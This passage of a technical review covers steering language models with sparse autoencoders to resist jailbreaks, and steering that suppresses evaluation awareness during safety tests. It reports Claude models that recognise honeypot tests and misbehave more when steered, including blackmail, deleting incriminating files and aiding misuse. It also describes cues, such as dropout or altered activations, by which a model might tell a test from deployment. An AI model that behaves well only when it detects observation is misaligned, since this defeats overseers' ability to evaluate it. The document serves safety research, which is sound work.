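where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in the request, $z_t^{(i)}$ holds the feature values in the plain prompt and $\tilde z_t^{(i)}$ holds those in the jailbreak. A positive entry means that the jailbreak weakened that feature.

To choose features, CC-Delta first drops any that differ in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflect the presence of a template rather than anything specific to jailbreaking. It then applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to each remaining feature. This test ranks the nonzero differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones hold more of the high ranks than chance would explain. It doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve, which SAE features rarely do.

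With about 65,000 features, testing each at the usual 5% level could let through more than 3,000 by chance. CC-Delta therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $F$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{F}\,q,$$

and accepts the first $k$ features. With $q = 0.05$, the procedure aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted features to 5%.

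CC-Delta ranks the accepted features by the size of their median difference relative to its standard deviation, and keeps the top $n$. While the model runs, it shifts these features by their average difference $\bar\Delta$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, and adds the reconstruction error $e$ back:

$$h' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\bigl(z + \alpha\,(m\odot\bar\Delta)\bigr) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + e.$$

Here $m$ is 1 for each selected feature and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The shift moves the activation back towards what it would have been without the jailbreak. Like any fixed shift of features, it adds a constant vector to $h$.

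The selected features are hard to interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked feature's label is about freedom of speech and assembly, which seems relevant, but other labels in the top ten are about musicians, healthy drinks and Java classes. The jailbreaks weakened all of the top 25 features, and only six of them activated at all on the words of a request placed inside a jailbreak. The leading features also have oddly similar average values on the plain requests, mostly just under 11. They may respond more to something the plain requests share, such as coming near the start of the prompt, than to the subjects in their labels. Assogba and colleagues deliberately ignored the labels when selecting features, and acknowledge that it remains difficult to explain the method's effect through individual features.

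### How well CC-Delta works

Assogba and colleagues tested chat versions of four models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) against thirteen attacks. They selected features using 2,020 pairs of prompts and only five of these attacks, all wrappers that leave the request's wording intact. The other eight were a sixth wrapper, six attacks that rewrite the request, and PAIR, in which another language model uses the target's replies to refine its prompt over up to twenty turns.

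The safety score is 100% minus the average harmfulness of the replies, as rated by two automated judges. The measures of side effects are MMLU, IFEval (which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions), and a fluency rating. The results reported for each method are from the safest setting that kept the loss on each measure within a chosen limit.

The main comparison was with Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which adds the average difference between activations without using an SAE. The table shows results for the twelve attacks other than PAIR, with a limit of 10 points. The reminder is a prompt telling the model to behave responsibly.

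| Model | Safety: no defence | Safety: reminder | Safety: CAA | Safety: CC-Delta | IFEval before → after CC-Delta | MMLU before → after CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9% | 60.1% | 60.4% | 63.3% | 65.7% → 56.4% | 56.8% → 55.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2% | 63.8% | 70.1% | 70.5% | 81.1% → 71.9% | 72.3% → 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 77.3% | 67.4% | 74.1% | 84.5% → 77.7% | 68.2% → 67.4% |
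| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3% | 64.1% | 57.3% | 70.4% | 80.2% → 72.8% | 74.3% → 73.7% |

CC-Delta beat CAA clearly on Llama and Qwen, narrowly on Gemma-2-2B and hardly at all on Gemma-2-9B. The comparison slightly favours CC-Delta because it has two settings to tune (the number of features and the strength), while CAA has one. The reminder had almost no downside and achieved more than half of CC-Delta's gain on every model, and on Llama it did better than CC-Delta.

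Instruction following declined most. Across the models, IFEval scores fell roughly linearly as safety rose. This makes sense because many jailbreaks work by giving the model instructions to obey, such as playing a character without rules. A vector that makes the model less responsive to such instructions may well make it less responsive to legitimate ones.

CC-Delta had a larger advantage over CAA under PAIR. The table gives the safety scores at two limits on the loss.

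| Model | No defence | CAA, limit 10 | CC-Delta, limit 10 | CAA, limit 25 | CC-Delta, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.0% | 24.4% | 29.6% | 48.4% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.4% | 21.8% | 25.2% | 22.4% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 18.3% | 32.0% | 18.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3% | 21.1% | 36.4% | 27.5% | 62.9% |

The features evidently help against attacks unlike the ones used to select them. But with the tighter limit, PAIR still elicited harmful answers most of the time. PAIR also uses only the model's replies, and Assogba and colleagues report no attack that uses gradients through the steered model, so a white-box attacker might succeed more often.

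They also tested OpenAI's moderation service as a filter on incoming prompts. It scored between 36% and 39% against PAIR, higher than CC-Delta on all four models at the 10-point limit. It also outscored CC-Delta on the other twelve attacks, by 8 to 19 points. CC-Delta can reach higher scores than the filter, but only with a larger loss elsewhere. However, they assumed the filter has no side effects, so any harmless prompts it blocks don't count against it.

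With no limit on the loss, CC-Delta's safety score on the twelve attacks reached about 99% on every model, but fluency fell to between 0% and 20%. The models were producing broken text, so the high score is little evidence of refusal.

### Why the two studies disagree

Assogba and colleagues attribute the poor results of earlier work mainly to changing too few features. O'Brien and colleagues clamped one feature, while CC-Delta often had to change tens or hundreds for a strong effect. A single feature may have to move far outside its normal range before the model's behaviour changes. In Phi-3 Mini, replies mostly began to change only when the clamp value exceeded 10. Spreading the change over many features lets each one move less.

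The number of features can't be the whole explanation, because many badly chosen features can be as harmful as one. Assogba and colleagues removed parts of their selection method one at a time on Llama. Making the model safer reduced its usefulness more when they averaged over the whole prompt instead of matching the request's words, and also when they replaced the statistical tests with a ranking by average difference. With both changes, the model became safe only by losing most of its usefulness.

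The methods also use different criteria to select features. A feature that fires during a refusal may represent the apologetic wording, the topic or the refusal itself, and O'Brien and colleagues' search even found the philosophy feature. CC-Delta keeps the request's words constant, which removes much of this ambiguity. When Assogba and colleagues applied the same word matching to CAA, stronger steering no longer improved safety, so the matching seems to help only with the SAE.

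Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements. Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B, and its MMLU score fell by 9 points in the first study and by less than 1 with CC-Delta. But the first intervention also had a larger effect on safety, raising refusals by 20 points, while CC-Delta raised its safety score by 7, though the two scales differ. MMLU can also miss damage to a model's writing, since the model only has to pick a letter. With CC-Delta at full strength, Llama still scored 64.4% on MMLU even though its fluency score was zero. The CC-Delta study did not include GSM8K, the test on which Phi-3 Mini's score fell most.

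The second study, by Assogba and colleagues, is more reassuring about over-refusal. It used about 16,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. As safety rose, compliance with these requests fell more slowly than IFEval scores or fluency. The studies also used different layers and SAEs, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

### Leaving harmless prompts alone

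A constant vector affects every prompt, so its side effects on harmless ones are hard to avoid. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as risky. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, build the condition into the steering itself. They don't use an SAE. They replace the constant vector with a matrix $M$ that computes a different vector for each activation:

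$$h' = h + \lambda M h.$$

Let the columns of $H_b$ be activations from harmless prompts and those of $H_m$ activations from malicious ones. The researchers want

$$M H_b \approx 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad M H_m \approx R,$$

where every column of $R$ is the refusal direction $r$. Harmless prompts then receive almost no steering, and malicious prompts receive the full refusal vector.

To meet the first condition, Sheng and colleagues look for directions in which harmless activations have little or no component. These are the eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^{\top}$ with eigenvalues at or near zero. If $U$ is the matrix of these eigenvectors, then $P = UU^{\top}$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies in these directions. Setting $M = NP$ therefore prevents the directions that harmless prompts use from affecting the steering, whatever $N$ is. They then choose $N$ by regularised least squares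 so that $NPH_m$ is close to $R$.

Suppose activations have three entries, and the third is always zero in the harmless sample. Then $P$ keeps only the third entry. If a malicious prompt has the activation $(2,\ 1,\ 0.5)$, the matrix can learn to add the refusal vector $r$ whenever the third entry is 0.5. A harmless prompt at $(3,\ 1,\ 0)$ receives no steering, but neither does a malicious prompt at $(2,\ 1,\ 0)$, because its third entry is also zero. A new harmless prompt at $(3,\ 1,\ 0.5)$ receives the full refusal vector, because its third entry differs from those in the harmless sample.

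The method therefore depends on how well the harmless sample covers ordinary use. Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest few eigenvalues as zero, so the protection for harmless prompts is approximate.

They tested chat versions of three models against seven jailbreaks, including GCG and PAIR.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks defeated: no steering | 48.0% | 20.6% | 24.7% |
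| Attacks defeated: constant refusal vector | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Attacks defeated: AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| Safe XSTest questions answered: no steering | 92.4% | 97.2% | 82.0% |
| Safe XSTest questions answered: constant refusal vector | 4.0% | 71.6% | 6.0% |
| Safe XSTest questions answered: AlphaSteer | 91.2% | 95.6% | 79.2% |
| GSM8K: no steering | 81% | 96% | 79% |
| GSM8K: constant refusal vector | 65% | 1% | 0% |
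| GSM8K: AlphaSteer | 84% | 95% | 79% |

This is a much better trade-off than either SAE method achieved, although the numbers aren't directly comparable because the attacks and judges differ. It suggests that deciding when to steer matters at least as much as finding a clean direction. A bad rule for when to steer can still do a lot of damage. CAST, an earlier method that steers only when an activation resembles known malicious ones, scored zero on GSM8K with all three models. Sheng and colleagues think it mistook the maths problems for malicious prompts.

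None of the seven attacks was designed to defeat AlphaSteer, and an attacker who knew about the matrix could try to write prompts that it treats as harmless. Sheng and colleagues note that they haven't tested larger models or reasoning models. AlphaSteer also lacks interpretable features, because the entries of $M$ have no labels.

### Better ways to choose features

Researchers in 2026 have mostly kept the SAE and tried to choose features more carefully. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) predicts how strongly a feature must be steered from the SAE's decoder alone. Adding $\alpha v_f$ to an activation changes its dot product with another feature's direction $v_g$ by $\alpha\,v_f\cdot v_g$. Steering a feature whose direction is close to many others therefore strengthens those features too, and if they share the target behaviour, a small $\alpha$ is enough. An isolated feature needs a larger one.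 This might explain why feature 22373 needed such a high clamp value, but nobody has measured how close its direction is to those of other features.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) builds a method on the same idea. It argues that selecting features by statistics alone is not optimal, and reports better steering after adding features similar to the ones selected. CC-Delta relies on statistical selection, so it might also benefit from adding similar features.

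Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, compares how often features fire instead of how strongly. If feature $i$ fires with probability $p_A$ in one dataset and $p_B$ in another, its contribution to the difference between them is

$$j_i = H\!\left(\tfrac{p_A+p_B}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(p_A) - \tfrac12 H(p_B),$$

where $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero if the feature fires equally often in both datasets, and highest if it always fires in one and never in the other. Morise's method predicts how a small push would change these firing rates, then picks the features that would most efficiently move the model away from harmful answers and towards harmless ones.

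In a small test on jailbreak prompts, Morise steered ten features of Llama-3.1-8B. The best version of the method scored 4.86 out of 5 for harmlessness, while the other conditions, including no steering, scored between 4.47 and 4.79. These scores were already so high that there was little room for a large gain. Only four of the ten features were explicitly about safety, agreement or refusal. The other six fired on phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". As with CC-Delta, the features useful for steering are often not the ones a person would choose by their labels.

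*REINS* strengthens refusal and also suppresses the features behind the harmful answer, arguing that strengthening refusal is not enough if those features stay active. It reports that earlier SAE methods were either too weak against complicated jailbreaks or looked safe only because the model's output collapsed. According to its abstract, REINS substantially reduces harmful answers and largely preserves general abilities.

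### Keeping or discarding the reconstruction error

Choosing better features still leaves part of the activation outside the SAE's control. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (June 2026) found that suppressed behaviour can return while the features stay clamped, mainly through the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. The improvements from CC-Delta and from clamping are real, but they don't show that the model can produce a harmful answer only through the edited features.

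Adding the error back keeps an imperfect reconstruction from doing harm by itself. Assogba and colleagues found some evidence of this when they ran CC-Delta with 13 SAEs for Gemma-2. Neither sparsity nor reconstruction quality consistently predicted how good the trade-off between safety and usefulness was. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids the reconstruction by adding a feature's decoder direction directly to the activation. The drawback is that anything the SAE fails to represent, including anything relevant to a harmful answer, reaches the later layers unchanged.

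Substitution discards the SAE's reconstruction error, so no information can reach later layers through it. This may be part of why substitution alone made models harder to jailbreak, but the model also loses any useful information the error contained. The choice of SAE also matters much more than when the error is kept, as the results for different sparsity levels in Gemma-2-9B suggest.

Discarding the error would not guarantee full control either, because a behaviour could still return through features that nobody has clamped. An obvious experiment would apply the same feature edit to the same chat model with and without the error added back, then compare refusals, jailbreaks and general abilities. None of these studies ran this experiment, so it is unclear how much extra control a developer would gain by accepting the loss in fidelity.

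## What does a safety test measure when it is run with steering switched on?

When a developer steers a model during a safety test and the model behaves worse, it may have stopped recognising the test, or the steering may have weakened the effects of its safety training. Anthropic has run such tests on several Claude models since September 2025, and misbehaviour usually rose a little. Comparisons with unrelated vectors suggest that the general disturbance caused by steering explains only part of the rise, but they can't show that the rest happens because the model no longer recognises the test.

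### Why developers suppress recognition of a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report published with the model, describes a test using 100 honeypots, artificial scenarios that tempt a model to do something harmful, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Claude took no harmful action in any of them, but in more than 80% it wrote that the scenario looked like a test.

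A perfect score of this kind is hard to interpret. Let $a$ be the share of prompts on which a model recognises a test, $m_1$ its rate of misbehaviour on those prompts and $m_0$ its rate on the others. The overall rate is

$$m = a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0.$$

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test ($m_1$ = 0%) and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't ($m_0$ = 10%). If it recognises 90% of the test prompts, the measured rate is 1%. In real use, where perhaps 5% of requests look like tests, the rate would be 9.5%. Developers use steering to bring $a$, the share of prompts the model recognises as tests, close to zero so that the measured rate approaches $m_0$. This works only if steering doesn't change $m_0$.

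Developers often build the steering vector from pairs of prompts. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2025) provided a set of pairs that later studies reuse. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to an AI evaluator, and the other tells it that it is talking to a real user. The difference between the model's activations on the two prompts gives a direction for evaluation awareness, and the developer steers against that direction during the test.

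A model can recognise a test without saying so, so discarding the replies that mention a test, though simpler, can miss some cases. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built directions from 16 of Hua and colleagues' pairs in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At the best layer of each model, the direction separated ordinary conversations from benchmark questions better than chance, but it barely predicted which replies would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted these mentions at least as well.

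### What happened in the Claude models

The table summarises the results for three models. In the automated audits, another language model sets up scenarios for Claude and scores its behaviour.

| Model | What Anthropic suppressed | Effect on misbehaviour | Control vectors | Effect of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 SAE features and 4 prompt contrasts | Honeypots: from 0% to at most 8–9% | 10 random SAE features | Stayed at 0% |
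| Claude Opus 4.5 | Several SAE features and 4 prompt contrasts | Audits: modest rise | Random SAE features | Similar but weaker rise |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 prompt contrasts | Audits: moderate rise from one contrast | Contrasts between neutral sentences | Much smaller effects |

For Sonnet 4.5, the SAE features included ones labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Anthropic chose the steering strength by trial and error, aiming for the largest effects that left the text coherent, and excluded garbled replies. Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made Claude mention tests less often. With most of them suppressed, Claude took harmful actions in 0% to 5% of the honeypots. The worst result was still below the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11% without steering.

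The effect of steering depended on the scenario. Without steering, Claude mentioned a test in all 50 scenarios about sabotaging research and never misbehaved. With steering, it misbehaved in one or a few of them. In a test about financial crimes, it never misbehaved with or without steering. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, saved during training, was more sensitive to steering, and some vectors pushed its rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots above that of Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that the final model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, but that training had also improved it in other ways.

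Anthropic removed material from Opus 4.5's training that it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness. The finished model still mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, but suppressing the vectors linked to evaluation awareness changed its behaviour less than it changed Sonnet 4.5's. Suppressing some of these vectors slightly increased blackmail, which random vectors did not do, while rates of research sabotage and framing people for crimes stayed the same. On tests of sycophancy and of helping to deceive users, suppressing several of the vectors worsened the model's scores, but suppressing others improved them, and random vectors sometimes had effects of similar size.

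In Opus 4.6, the vector that raised misbehaviour came from the contrast between a test in a simulated conversation and a normal conversation. Anthropic found that cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts increased the most. Blackmail, sabotage, framing, deception and sycophancy stayed near zero under all the vectors. The steered model misbehaved more in the audits than Opus 4.5 did without steering, but less than Sonnet 4.5.

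*Evaluation Awareness*, a second-hand summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), describes a similar pattern, in which the model cooperated more with misuse but its deception and power-seeking changed little. Such tests will probably be needed for some time, since Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than Anthropic's earlier models did.

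### What control vectors can separate

Random vectors can weaken refusal, so some rise in misbehaviour is possible whatever the vector represents. A control vector of the same length lets a developer split the rise into two parts:

$$m_{\text{aware}} - m_{\text{none}} = (m_{\text{control}} - m_{\text{none}}) + (m_{\text{aware}} - m_{\text{control}}).$$

The difference between the misbehavior rates with control vectors and without steering estimates the effect of steering in general. The difference between the rates with the awareness vector and with control vectors estimates the effect of the awareness direction in particular. If a model misbehaves 2% of the time without steering, 4% with control vectors and 7% with the awareness vector, steering in general accounts for 2 points of the 5-point increase and the awareness direction for the other 3.

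On the Sonnet 4.5 honeypots, ten random features, each tried on the 100 scenarios, produced no harmful actions. General disturbance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the increases in harmful actions from SAE features of the same length. In the Opus 4.5 audits, general disturbance probably explains some of the rise. Anthropic draws the same conclusion and attributes that part to steering pushing the model away from its normal range of activations.

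For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave the random features the same length as the other SAE features but didn't standardise the length of the four prompt contrasts, so the ten controls are a weaker check on those four. This affects one of the card's main examples, in which Claude deletes incriminating files after Anthropic suppresses a prompt contrast.

Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by different amounts. A randomly chosen SAE feature is usually inactive, so it probably has little to do with what the model is computing. Anthropic selected several of the awareness features because their activity on misalignment tests had increased over training. Subtracting an active feature removes information that the model may be using, while subtracting an inactive one adds an unusual disturbance. A closer control would be a feature that is equally active in the honeypots but unrelated to testing.

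The controls for Opus 4.6 were better in one respect, because Anthropic built them with the same procedure as the awareness vectors. It used pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving. But trains have little to do with the decisions Claude makes in an audit, so these controls may still be too weak a comparison.

A random vector cannot show what the second bracket consists of. Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" might stop Claude recognising a test, but it might also make Claude less wary of scams and manipulation. A deployed model would keep that wariness, so the test would then overstate how badly it behaves. In the first formula, the steering would have both lowered $a$ and raised $m_0$.

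Anthropic raises a version of this problem for Opus 4.6. The model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, and it may do this in real conversations too. This is a serious possibility because the steering had its largest effect on cooperation with misuse. A user trying to trick a model and a tester pretending to do so may send exactly the same message.

The Sonnet 4.5 card also acknowledges that a vector might combine evaluation awareness with a tendency to behave ethically. Anthropic considers this less likely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't appear to represent ethics. That argument is fairly weak, because the JSON vector that Xiong and colleagues tested came from formatting instructions and still made models refuse less.

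The reply in which Claude deletes the files is ambiguous for the same reason. Claude gave no reasoning about the deletion, though it usually does when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have degraded its reasoning. A filter for garbled text would not catch either problem.

Anthropic also looked for evidence without changing the model's activations. It collected 1,000 replies that the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 gave to the honeypots, and measured four awareness features in each. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the features were slightly better than chance at predicting which ones were harmful. Steering can't have caused this link, but the link was weak, and a correlation doesn't show that the features prevented the harmful actions. The result modestly supports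 the view that unspoken recognition of a test improves Claude's behaviour.

### Why an unchanged rate may not be reassuring

A low rate of misbehaviour under steering is informative only if the steering stopped the model from recognising the test. Anthropic checked this in the blackmail scenarios for Opus 4.6 with an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each reply and counted the reply as showing awareness if the oracle's description of any of them suggested a test. Steering almost eliminated written mentions of a test. It also substantially reduced this measure of unspoken awareness, but the rate remained fairly high.

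The counting rule could exaggerate how much test awareness remained. If the oracle wrongly detected test awareness at 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 64% of replies from a model with no awareness. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the absence of written mentions as proof that the steering worked. The model may still have recognised the scenario as a test, which could partly explain the near-zero blackmail rate.

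*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering the open-weight model Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B to suppress evaluation awareness left its self-preservation score nearly unchanged, while strengthening that awareness lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. The drop suggests that recognising a test can improve this model's behaviour, though part of it could come from steering in general, because the comparison did not include a random vector. The suppression result is weak evidence of how the model would behave without that recognition. Words indicating awareness appeared in only 0.8% of its unsteered replies, so there may have been almost nothing to suppress.

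Heidari and colleagues found the same limit. Steering towards evaluation awareness made three of four models mention tests more often, but steering away from it didn't consistently reduce mentions, which were already close to zero.

### Can a model detect the intervention?

Using steering to imitate deployment assumes that the model doesn't detect the steering. If it does, the altered activations could become a new sign that it is being tested. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight open-weight models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, can detect changes that have no meaning of their own. In each prompt, they disturbed the activations for one of two sentences and asked the model which sentence was affected. They either added Gaussian noise or used dropout, which sets random entries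 to zero and rescales the rest.

When the disturbance was strong enough, every model identified the disturbed sentence at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. When asked instead which sentence was about a certain topic, the models stayed above 95% accuracy across a range of strengths at which they could also locate the disturbance, so they weren't simply picking the disturbed sentence whatever the question.

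In a harder version, the models saw one sentence and had to say whether anyone had disturbed it. Without a disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. With the strongest disturbances, most models answered "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. Olmo3.1-32B rarely answered "yes", although it had located disturbed sentences accurately. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no information about an intervention.

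Steering vectors seem harder for ordinary models to report. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) added vectors for concepts such as "London" to seven open-weight chat models. Before being fine-tuned to detect steering, the models reported the intervention at most 8.1% of the time. Afterwards, the best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it hadn't seen in training, with no false alarms. Detection didn't help the models resist steering, and all five models tested for this were easier to steer towards a wrong answer after fine-tuning.

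Neither study shows that a model behaves better in a safety test because it has detected an intervention. The models answered direct questions about their activations. The dropout and noise affected one sentence at a time, whereas Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 at every token, leaving no unaltered text in the prompt for comparison. *Steering Awareness* cites Lindsey (2025), who found that commercial Claude models detect injected vectors unreliably.

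The findings still weaken the assumption that the intervention goes unnoticed. If a model came to associate altered activations with testing, steering that suppressed one sign of a test would introduce another. The test could then underestimate the rate of misbehaviour, so finding that rate unchanged under steering would be less reassuring. Random vectors would only partly control for this, because a model may detect some directions and miss others. One fine-tuned model missed random directions entirely, and its detection of a vector was almost perfectly correlated with that vector's similarity to those used in training.

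Some developers use dropout during training but switch it off afterwards. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B showed signs of distinguishing dropout from Gaussian noise without being given examples. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a model could use dropout to tell training from deployment, even if the prompts were identical. Making the test scenarios more realistic would not remove this cue.

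## How should the side effects of an attached tool be tested?

A good test runs the same prompts through the model with and without the tool, includes controls that help explain any difference, and counts the individual answers that change. Published studies have each done only part of this, which leaves their results open to more than one explanation. Saiyed and colleagues varied the SAE and the layer, and let the attacker optimise with the SAE in place, but they don't report a noise control, an error-preserving pass or a test on harmless requests. Assogba and colleagues measured over-refusal, capability and fluency, but they tested an error-preserving edit, so their results don't apply to substitution.

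### Which versions of the model to compare

The table lists the recommended versions and the mistake that each one helps to prevent.

| Version | What happens to the activation | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model, run several times | Nothing | Treating run-to-run variation as an effect of the tool |
| Read-only hook | Nothing | Blaming the tool for a bug in the code that attaches it |
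| Error-preserving pass with no edit | Nothing, apart from rounding | Blaming the SAE for a bug in the encoding or decoding step |
| Substitution | It loses the reconstruction error | Assuming that substitution is as safe as an error-preserving edit |
| Noise as large as the reconstruction error | It moves equally far in a random direction | Crediting the SAE with something any disturbance would do |
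| Other SAEs, layers and steering strengths | It depends on the setting | Generalising from one setting |

The developer needs to run the unmodified model several times because its refusals can change between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a test in which Llama-3.1-8B, with no tool attached, received 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. The model's safety decision changed at least once for 32% of the prompts. Two runs would differ on fewer prompts than twenty, so a developer comparing the model with and without a tool can't use this figure as a baseline and has to measure one directly.

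Always choosing the most probable token removes random sampling, but small numerical differences remain. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressing a small decision-making model, describes measuring them by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders and counting how many decisions change. The same check would work for a chat model's refusals.

A hook is code that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes its computation. If it only copies the activation, the model's answers should stay the same. If they change by more than the baseline variation, the hook is probably overwriting the activation by accident or changing the numerical precision.

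The error-preserving pass also tests the encoding and decoding steps. Saiyed and colleagues ran their models in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding alone could change a few close decisions in such a pass. Encoding and decoding in 32-bit precision would make that less likely.

This pass restores the original activation even with a bad SAE, so it can't detect an SAE meant for another layer. To catch that mistake, a developer should measure the SAE's L0 and variance explained on chat conversations and compare them with the published values. The developer should also record whether the model is the pretrained or the chat version, since uncertainty about this makes the Gemma results of Saiyed and colleagues hard to interpret.

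For the noise control, the developer repeats Gurnee's comparison between an SAE reconstruction and noise as large as the reconstruction's error, but counts refusals in a chat model. If the noise changes refusals as much as substituting the reconstruction does, the developer doesn't need the SAE's sparsity or features to explain the change.

Lee and Heimersheim's results for GPT-2 suggest that evenly spread noise may disturb a model too little. There is a similar problem in research on quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites Razan and Shivam (2026), who compared random noise in a model's weights with the real error from 4-bit quantization. Using the noise to predict changes in refusal gave too low a count.

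A useful second noise control would therefore be the reconstruction error from a randomly chosen token in another prompt, scaled to the right length. This vector points in a direction typical of the SAE's errors but is unrelated to the current token. If it has the same effect as substitution, the loss of information about the current token is unlikely to be the cause. For steering, the corresponding controls are random vectors and vectors for unrelated concepts, as in Anthropic's audits.

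Finally, developers should test more than one setting, because results have differed sharply between two SAEs at the same layer and between nearby steering strengths. They should test strengths below the intended one and somewhat above it.

### What to measure in each version

Every version needs a test of both harmful compliance and over-refusal. XSTest is convenient because it contains 250 safe prompts and 200 contrasting unsafe ones, so it can show whether the model still distinguishes the two. OR-Bench, which Assogba and colleagues used, is much larger and can detect smaller changes.

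Tests should measure the attack success rate (ASR) with both transferred attacks, which are developed against the model without the tool, and adaptive attacks, which are developed against the model with the tool attached. Comparing each result with the ASR for the plain request can reveal that the search for an attack worked poorly, as can happen with gradient masking.

Capability tests should include tasks that require writing, such as GSM8K, because MMLU can miss damage to a model's text, as it did with CC-Delta. Tests should also measure fluency on both harmless and harmful prompts. If the text deteriorates on both, fewer harmful answers don't mean the model has become safer.

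### How an unchanged average can hide many changes

A rate such as accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The clearest numbers come from research on compression. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared quantized models with the originals and counted flips, meaning answers that changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Across six quantization methods and seven tasks, accuracy changed by no more than about 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

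Dutta and colleagues found that the two most probable options were closer in probability when a model was wrong than when it was right, so the small errors introduced by compression were more likely to change a wrong answer. In the chat version of Llama-2-70B, one 4-bit compression method changed 5.0% of the correct answers on MMLU and 13.2% of the incorrect ones. Some of the incorrect answers became correct by chance, which offset much of the loss in accuracy.

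Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found the same pattern in a larger set of public results. In 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original, the share of questions whose correctness changed was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they didn't get the same questions right.

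Refusal rates can hide changes in the same way. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small models refused on average 18.6% of XSTest's safe prompts before quantization and 19.1% after 4-bit quantization. But the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. These changes cancelled out across models, and changes can also cancel out across prompts within one model.

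A report on a tool should give, next to each rate, the number of refusals that turned into harmful answers and the number of harmful answers that turned into refusals. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) divides the number of refusals that turned into compliance by the number of prompts the original model refused. It uses this ConditionalFlip rate as its main safety measure because requests that the original model already answered don't lower it.

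For plain harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the published rates correspond to about 41 harmful answers out of 218 without the SAE and 57 with substitution. The number of requests whose outcome changed could be from 16 to 98. For example, 26 requests might have newly received a harmful answer while 10 no longer did. In that case, if the model originally refused all 177 requests that didn't get a harmful answer without the SAE, the ConditionalFlip rate would be 26/177, or 14.7%, twice the net rise of 7.3 points.

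Some flips would happen without any tool, so the developer should compare these counts with the number of flips between two runs of the unmodified model. The developer could also record how probable each refusal was. Razan and Shivam found that quantization broke the refusals that were least probable in the original model, and the same may be true of interpretability tools. If so, a developer could predict which refusals a tool is most likely to break.

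### An existing benchmark for steering

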